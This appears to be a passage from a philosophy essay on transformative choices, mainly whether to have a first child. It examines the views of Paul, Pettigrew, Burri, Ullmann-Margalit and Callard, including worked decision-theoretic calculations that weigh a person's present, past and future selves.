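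Bratman can answer that a person whose life was made up of such moments would not have directed it. That seems right about the student who changes her course every day, but it is much less convincing about somebody who changes direction once, after twenty-five years, and then keeps his new values. A rule that told people to keep such plans regardless would bind them to whatever they happened to want when they were young.

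So even if some rational requirements apply across time, the Russian probably doesn't violate them by changing. Bratman makes a modest case for keeping plans stable, and it is most plausible when a person still has the reasons that led her to adopt the plan. The driver still wants to reach San Francisco, and the student still wants a degree. The Russian planned to give his land away because he was a socialist, but at 50 he no longer is.

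## The choice to become a parent

The young Russian expected his ideals to fade whatever he signed, but for someone deciding whether to have a child, the choice itself may change what she wants. Suppose Marta is 35 and has no children. She likes her work, her flat and her evenings with friends, and thinks she would enjoy life as a parent less. But she has watched several friends have children and come to prefer an afternoon with a toddler to the evenings they used to love. She expects she would change in the same way.

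The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make this choice rationally in the way they usually try to. Her argument raises two problems that are easy to confuse. First, Marta doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her. Second, even if she did, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her current preferences or by those she would have as a parent.

### Mary, Vegemite and a first child

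Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes how couples are supposed to decide whether to have a child. They imagine what having one would be like, compare this with a childless life, and choose whichever seems better. In terms of decision theory, they estimate how good each outcome would be and how probable it is. Paul objects that they have no way to estimate how good having a child would be.

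She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or terrifying, so she can't put a value on it.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it. She calls it personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian spread, is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anyone's values. Paul thinks that having a first child usually does both. Her argument needs only the epistemic kind:

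- To choose rationally by what an outcome would be like, a person must be able to give it at least a rough value.
- Nobody can do this for an epistemically transformative experience before having it.
- Having a first child is such an experience.
- So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to stay childless, on the basis of what having one would be like.

People can still base the choice on other reasons. Paul mentions that people once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm. But she thinks the experience could be so good or so bad that it would outweigh everything else.

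Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how probable the outcomes are, but Paul argues that these don't help either. A cautious diner at an unfamiliar restaurant can order the steak because the worst steak is better than the worst fish, but she knows this only because she has eaten bad fish before. On Paul's view, Marta has no comparable experience, because looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own.

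### Asking other parents

The obvious remedy is to ask people who have children. Paul replies that people can't learn what an experience is like from a description if they have had nothing similar. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa answer that Marta needs to know how good the experience would be, which she can learn without knowing how it would feel. This seems right, because someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know how it feels but still has excellent reason to avoid it.

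Paul would say that Marta needs to know how intense the experience would be, not just whether it would be "good" or "bad". But Paul accepts that rough values are enough for a rational choice, and parents can say a lot about intensity, for example by describing what they would give up to keep the life they have. The greater difficulty is that parents disagree about parenthood, whereas almost everyone dislikes a broken leg.

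Paul cites research by Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon in which no group of parents, including those whose children had left home, reported greater emotional well-being than people without children. Another study she cites found that fathers were more satisfied with their lives than childless men, but that mothers were not more satisfied than childless women. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regretted becoming parents. These figures are averages, and parents may have differed from childless people before they had children.

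Paul thinks that following such averages would mean ignoring one's own feelings. She imagines Anne, who has always believed that a child would make her miserable but has one because the statistics favour it. Anne's decision is odd, but only because she ignores relevant evidence. Anne could instead look for parents who once felt as she does and ask how things turned out for them. Paul replies that researchers don't yet know which traits predict who will be glad to have had a child. That gives Anne good reason to be unsure, but not to treat all estimates as equally good.

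In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin objects more generally that what an experience is like for someone depends on what happens and on what she is like, and that she can find out about both beforehand. Marta needs only a reasonable expectation of what parenthood will be like, which is much less than the ability to imagine it. So a defender of Paul can't settle the matter by pointing to Mary, who knows all the facts on which the experience of red depends and still can't imagine it.

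If Paul is right, people should also be unusually bad at predicting how life-changing events will affect them. Mathony and Messerli compared predictions across existing studies and found that people were wrong about their future happiness about as often for transformative events as for other events. People may predict parenthood tolerably well or predict everything badly, but in either case the first child doesn't seem to be an exception.

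### When the experience is only part of the decision

Marta may also be able to decide without knowing what parenthood would be like. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli propose that people score how far each consideration favours an option, weight the scores and add them up. Suppose her partner's wish for a child counts for 40 per cent of the decision, money for 35 per cent and the experience for 25 per cent. Her partner is wholly in favour and money favours neither side, so having a child scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575. Staying childless scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.425, even if the experience of parenthood would be dreadful.

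When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much such considerations mattered to them, respondents often gave the experience a small enough weight for this method to work. People with children gave roughly the same weights as people without. This is some indirect evidence that parenthood changes values less than Paul supposes. However, the survey compared different people rather than following the same people through a birth, and two people who both give the experience 25 per cent may want opposite things from it. Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett object that people may play down the experience just because they find it hard to evaluate.

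Many people would refuse a machine that could give them any experience they liked, which is an independent reason to think that experience isn't all that matters. A mother usually wants her child to flourish, not just to experience raising a flourishing child. It would be unusual to choose parenthood only for how it would feel.

Paul proposes a solution in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A person can ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, whatever it turns out to be. Marta can answer this without predicting anything. But curiosity is a weak basis for the decision. Marta could also discover what it is like to lose a leg, and to explain why she doesn't want to, she would need some idea of how bad it is.

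Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that decision theory can treat uncertainty about how good an outcome would be like any other uncertainty. If Marta thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance that it would be worth 2, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Paul objects that a choice based on statistics about others would not be authentic, because Marta could not imagine the life she was choosing. Sarah Moss objects that such statistics don't give Marta knowledge. Pettigrew replies that Marta needs only justified beliefs, which she can have if she uses the statistics carefully. His argument seems stronger than theirs. But the other problem is whether Marta should use the values she would have as a parent, as his calculation assumes.

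### Two selves and three numbers

Suppose Marta knows exactly how she would feel either way. At 35 she values parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 7. If she has a child, she will later value parenthood at 10, and if she doesn't, she will still value childlessness at 7.

Yoaav Isaacs thinks a person should maximise expected utility by her present values, so Marta should stay childless. This fits the usual idea that rational people take the best means to the ends they have. But she will live with the decision for decades, and on Isaacs's view, the fact that she would come to love being a parent matters only if she already cares about satisfying her later preferences.

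She could instead use only the values she will have later, which favour parenthood by 10 to 7. Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows the problem with this. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child and not a different one. Most people would still think she should wait. So a choice isn't justified just because the person who makes it will later be glad of it.

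Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade with the question of whether to adopt a child, takes a middle course. Pettigrew describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values, and his present self as deciding for all of them. The present self should use its own beliefs about the world but a weighted average of everyone's utilities. With two selves, if w is the weight of the present one, the value of an outcome is

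w × (its utility now) + (1 − w) × (its utility later)

| Weight on Marta's present self | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 | 7 |

If she is unsure how she will feel, she uses the expected value for her later self. With a one-in-five chance that parenthood will be worth only 2 to her, that expected value is 8.4. The last figure for parenthood then falls to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8.4 = 6.64, so she should stay childless after all.

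Pettigrew argues that the selves' ratings should be averaged because a compromise shouldn't be further from their views than it has to be. If the two selves rate parenthood at 4 and 10, a joint rating of 12 is needlessly far from both, because 10 is closer to each. Any rating between 4 and 10 is a weighted average of the two, and moving it closer to one self's rating moves it further from the other's.

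### What fixes the weights

In this example, Marta should have a child if her present self gets less than half the weight, and should not if it gets more. Her choice therefore depends almost entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few constraints on them.

Pettigrew denies that reason requires a person to give equal weight to her selves at every age, though that might seem the fairest rule. A woman of 35 who had to count her wishes at 85 as heavily as her present ones could feel alienated from her own decisions. Following Parfit, he suggests that she give more weight to the selves she is more closely connected to, for instance by shared memories and values. He considers this reasonable but not rationally required.

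In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Susanne Burri objects that this leaves people with little practical guidance. Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but expects to want the money for portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew would have Fernando follow his present values, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but expects to prefer charity later, and who by the same reasoning should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it also allows almost any reason for choosing the weights.

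Burri's objection is fair, though she doubts that any other decision theory could do much better. The formula does at least show Marta what she has to decide. If her choice depends on whether her present self gets 45 or 55 per cent of the weight, she also learns that neither option is clearly a mistake.

### Whether the numbers share a scale

The sum makes sense only if a 10 from Marta the parent means more than a 7 from Marta at 35. Utilities measured in the usual way don't guarantee this. We could add 3 to every rating the parent gives, and the new numbers would represent her preferences just as well. But with equal weights, parenthood would be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 13 = 8.5, and the tie with childlessness would disappear although nobody's preferences had changed.

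We might give each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream by imagining worse and worse tortures. We might instead look for something that Marta values equally before and after, such as chocolate ice cream. But when she rates eating ice cream, she is rating a whole situation, and once she is a happy parent she will rate nearly every situation in her life more highly. How much more she likes chocolate than vanilla may stay the same. If so, that difference fixes the size of a unit on the two scales, but not where zero is.

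Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change over time with a difference between outcomes. Suppose that at 35 Marta valued a life of chronic illness at 1 and childlessness at 7, a gap of 6. If she can judge as a parent that the value she gives parenthood has risen by the size of that gap, it has gone from 4 to 4 + 6 = 10. A second comparison of this kind fixes the rest of the scale.

This is ingenious, but Marta needs the answer before she has a child. She could ask parents to make the comparison, but they would have to remember how strongly they once wanted other things, and people often misremember such feelings. Isaacs objects that ordinary utilities can't be compared between selves, so Pettigrew needs a richer notion of utility. Pettigrew accepts that something must be added and thinks people can supply it by introspection. They probably can when the differences are large, but it is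 hard to believe they can tell a 10 from a 9, and that difference could decide a close case.

### Whether past selves deserve a say

Suppose Marta longed for a child throughout her twenties and worked long hours partly to save for one, but at 35 she no longer wants one. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew disagrees. He describes Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. The grandmother has died, but we would not think Roshni unreasonable for giving some weight to her grandmother's wishes. He argues that a person who benefits from her past selves' sacrifices may likewise give some weight to what they wanted.

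Suppose Marta's past self rated parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 5, and she gives those ratings a weight of 0.1, with 0.5 for her present self's ratings and 0.4 for her later self's. Parenthood then scores 0.9 + 2 + 4 = 6.9 and childlessness 0.5 + 3.5 + 2.8 = 6.8. If she ignored her past self and kept the other two weights in the same proportion, parenthood would score about 6.7 and childlessness 7. So even a small weight for the past can change which option scores higher.

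A critic can point out that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope, whereas Marta gave up hers. Pettigrew replies that Marta's past self never changed its mind either, because it went out of existence with its wishes intact. This reply will persuade only people who already think of Marta as a group of selves. On the ordinary view, Marta herself made the sacrifice, and she is free to decide that it was for something she no longer wants. It is still plausible that she may give her old wishes weight if she likes. Pettigrew argues that she should give them some weight when she justly benefits from her past selves' sacrifices, though he sees this as closer to a moral than a rational requirement. That claim is harder to accept, because it depends much more on treating her past selves as other people she can owe something to.

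### Becoming someone easily pleased

If later satisfaction counts, people might seem to have a reason to turn themselves into whoever is easiest to satisfy. In a mild case from Pettigrew, Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and the police, where she would have little freedom. She expects that police work would make her more conformist, and that she would then be very slightly more satisfied than in conservation.

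The weighted sum doesn't always favour police work. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her now and later, and police work is worth 4 now and 7.5 later. With equal weights, conservation scores 7 and police work scores 5.75, because her present dislike of police work outweighs the small gain in later satisfaction.

A more extreme case is harder to deal with. Suppose a treatment would make Marta perfectly content to stare at a wall all day. She rates that life 0 now but would rate it 20 afterwards. If both ratings get equal weight, the life scores 10 and beats her present one. Pettigrew can answer that Marta has so little in common with her later self that she should give that self's rating much less weight. At a weight of 0.2, the life scores only 4. Burri explains that weights based on closeness keep people from dropping their values as soon as other values would be better satisfied. But a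 treatment that raised the later rating to 50 would bring the score back to 10, so a low weight protects Marta's values only if ratings have an upper limit.

If Marta protects herself by giving little weight to selves with unfamiliar values, she must also give little weight to herself as a loving parent. With a weight of 0.2 on that self, parenthood scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. The score depends only on how satisfied each self is and how much weight it gets, so learning to love a child and learning to love a wall score the same if the satisfaction and weights are the same. Pettigrew would not accept that one of these loves is objectively better, because he assumes in the book that there is no single correct set of values.

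On Pettigrew's view, Marta is also coherent if each decision gives all her selves their due weight at the time, even if a later decision reverses an earlier one. Suppose she always gives her present self a weight of 0.6 and her other self 0.4. At 35 she prefers childlessness by 7 to 6.4. If she has a child anyway, the parent becomes the present self, and parenthood scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If the parent rates childlessness at 3, it scores only 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6. Marta would now pay to remain a parent, though at 35 she would have paid to avoid becoming one. Arif Ahmed has argued that preferences which reverse through changes in how people discount the future are irrational, because a dealer could exploit them. Pettigrew replies that Marta may never meet such a dealer, and that no other set of preferences would serve her better in every choice she might face.

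### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that there was any such calculation to make. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she said a person is "opting" when they make a choice that will transform them and can't be undone, they know this when they choose, and the rejected option stays on their mind. Her example is a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as he thought his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy.

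He made a mistake by his old values but not by his new ones. To compare two options in the ordinary way, a person must judge both by the same set of beliefs and desires. The man has one set before the choice and another after it, and Ullmann-Margalit saw no neutral position from which to choose between them. On her view, he may be perfectly coherent both before and after having the child, but ordinary standards of rational choice don't connect his old beliefs and desires to his new ones.

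Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses an idea he finds in her paper, that the man could ask which preferences he would prefer to have. If he wanted to enjoy family life, even though he didn't yet, that would favour having the child. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences tend to change too. The man would rather not become a contented bore, but once he is one he will probably be glad of it. Pettigrew also sees no reason why higher-order preferences should overrule the rest. An ambitious woman may wish she liked staying at home, and still be miserable if she does stay at home.

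Ullmann-Margalit is persuasive about cases in which the earlier and later selves disagree, but in many transformative choices they agree. If Marta would hate parenthood now and hate it just as much later, her decision is easy, even if parenthood would change her in other ways. A very lopsided disagreement may also be easier to settle than an even one. If someone would mildly dislike a new life for a month and then love it for forty years, ordinary comparison still seems possible.

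### Callard on working towards a value

Agnes Callard thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit go wrong by looking for a single moment of choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people often acquire new values gradually and through their own efforts. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has a value she can't yet hear. She can't give the music lover's reason for listening, since she doesn't love the music yet. But she wants more than an easy grade, and she would think she was taking the class badly if that were all she wanted.

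Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better reason that she doesn't yet fully grasp. The student knows that her present reason is inadequate and expects to understand later why the music was worth the effort. She is still learning to want music appreciation, whereas Stigler and Becker's listener wants it from the start and only has to get better at producing it.

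Becoming a parent can happen in a similar way. Marta might spend weekends with her niece, notice that she is bored, and try to see what her sister finds so absorbing. She might talk to her partner about what kind of parents they would be, and go on learning to be a parent for years after the birth. By the time she decides, she would know something about the life she is comparing with her present one. Paul would say that time with a niece can't show her what it is like to have a child of her own. Callard can accept this, because an aspiring person needs to understand only enough to take the next step.

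On this account, Marta's earlier and later values fit together if she came to the later ones by trying to understand them. She doesn't have to bargain between two selves with fixed wishes, because her younger self already treats the older one as better placed to judge. The account also helps with a case that troubles other views, which Pettigrew bases on work by Paul and Cass Sunstein. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child, and he comes to love the child so much that he is glad it did. His later satisfaction is as great as any other parent's, but he did not work towards it, so Callard would not count the change as his own achievement.

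The main difficulty is that people can aspire to things that turn out to be worthless. A cult recruit may also sense a value he can't yet see, work hard to appreciate it, and end up sure he was right. Callard can say that the recruit has failed, because aspiring means trying to see a value that is really there. But this answer requires some values to be better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, which Pettigrew doesn't assume. It also doesn't help the recruit at the start, when he has the same kind of reason as the music student.

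Some people have a child by accident, with no wish to become parents, and love it within a week. They made no effort to acquire their new values, so they didn't aspire in Callard's sense, and her account doesn't show how these values fit with their old ones. Yet few of these parents would say they had stopped making sense as a single person, and it would be odd to think them less coherent than a couple who spent ten years preparing.
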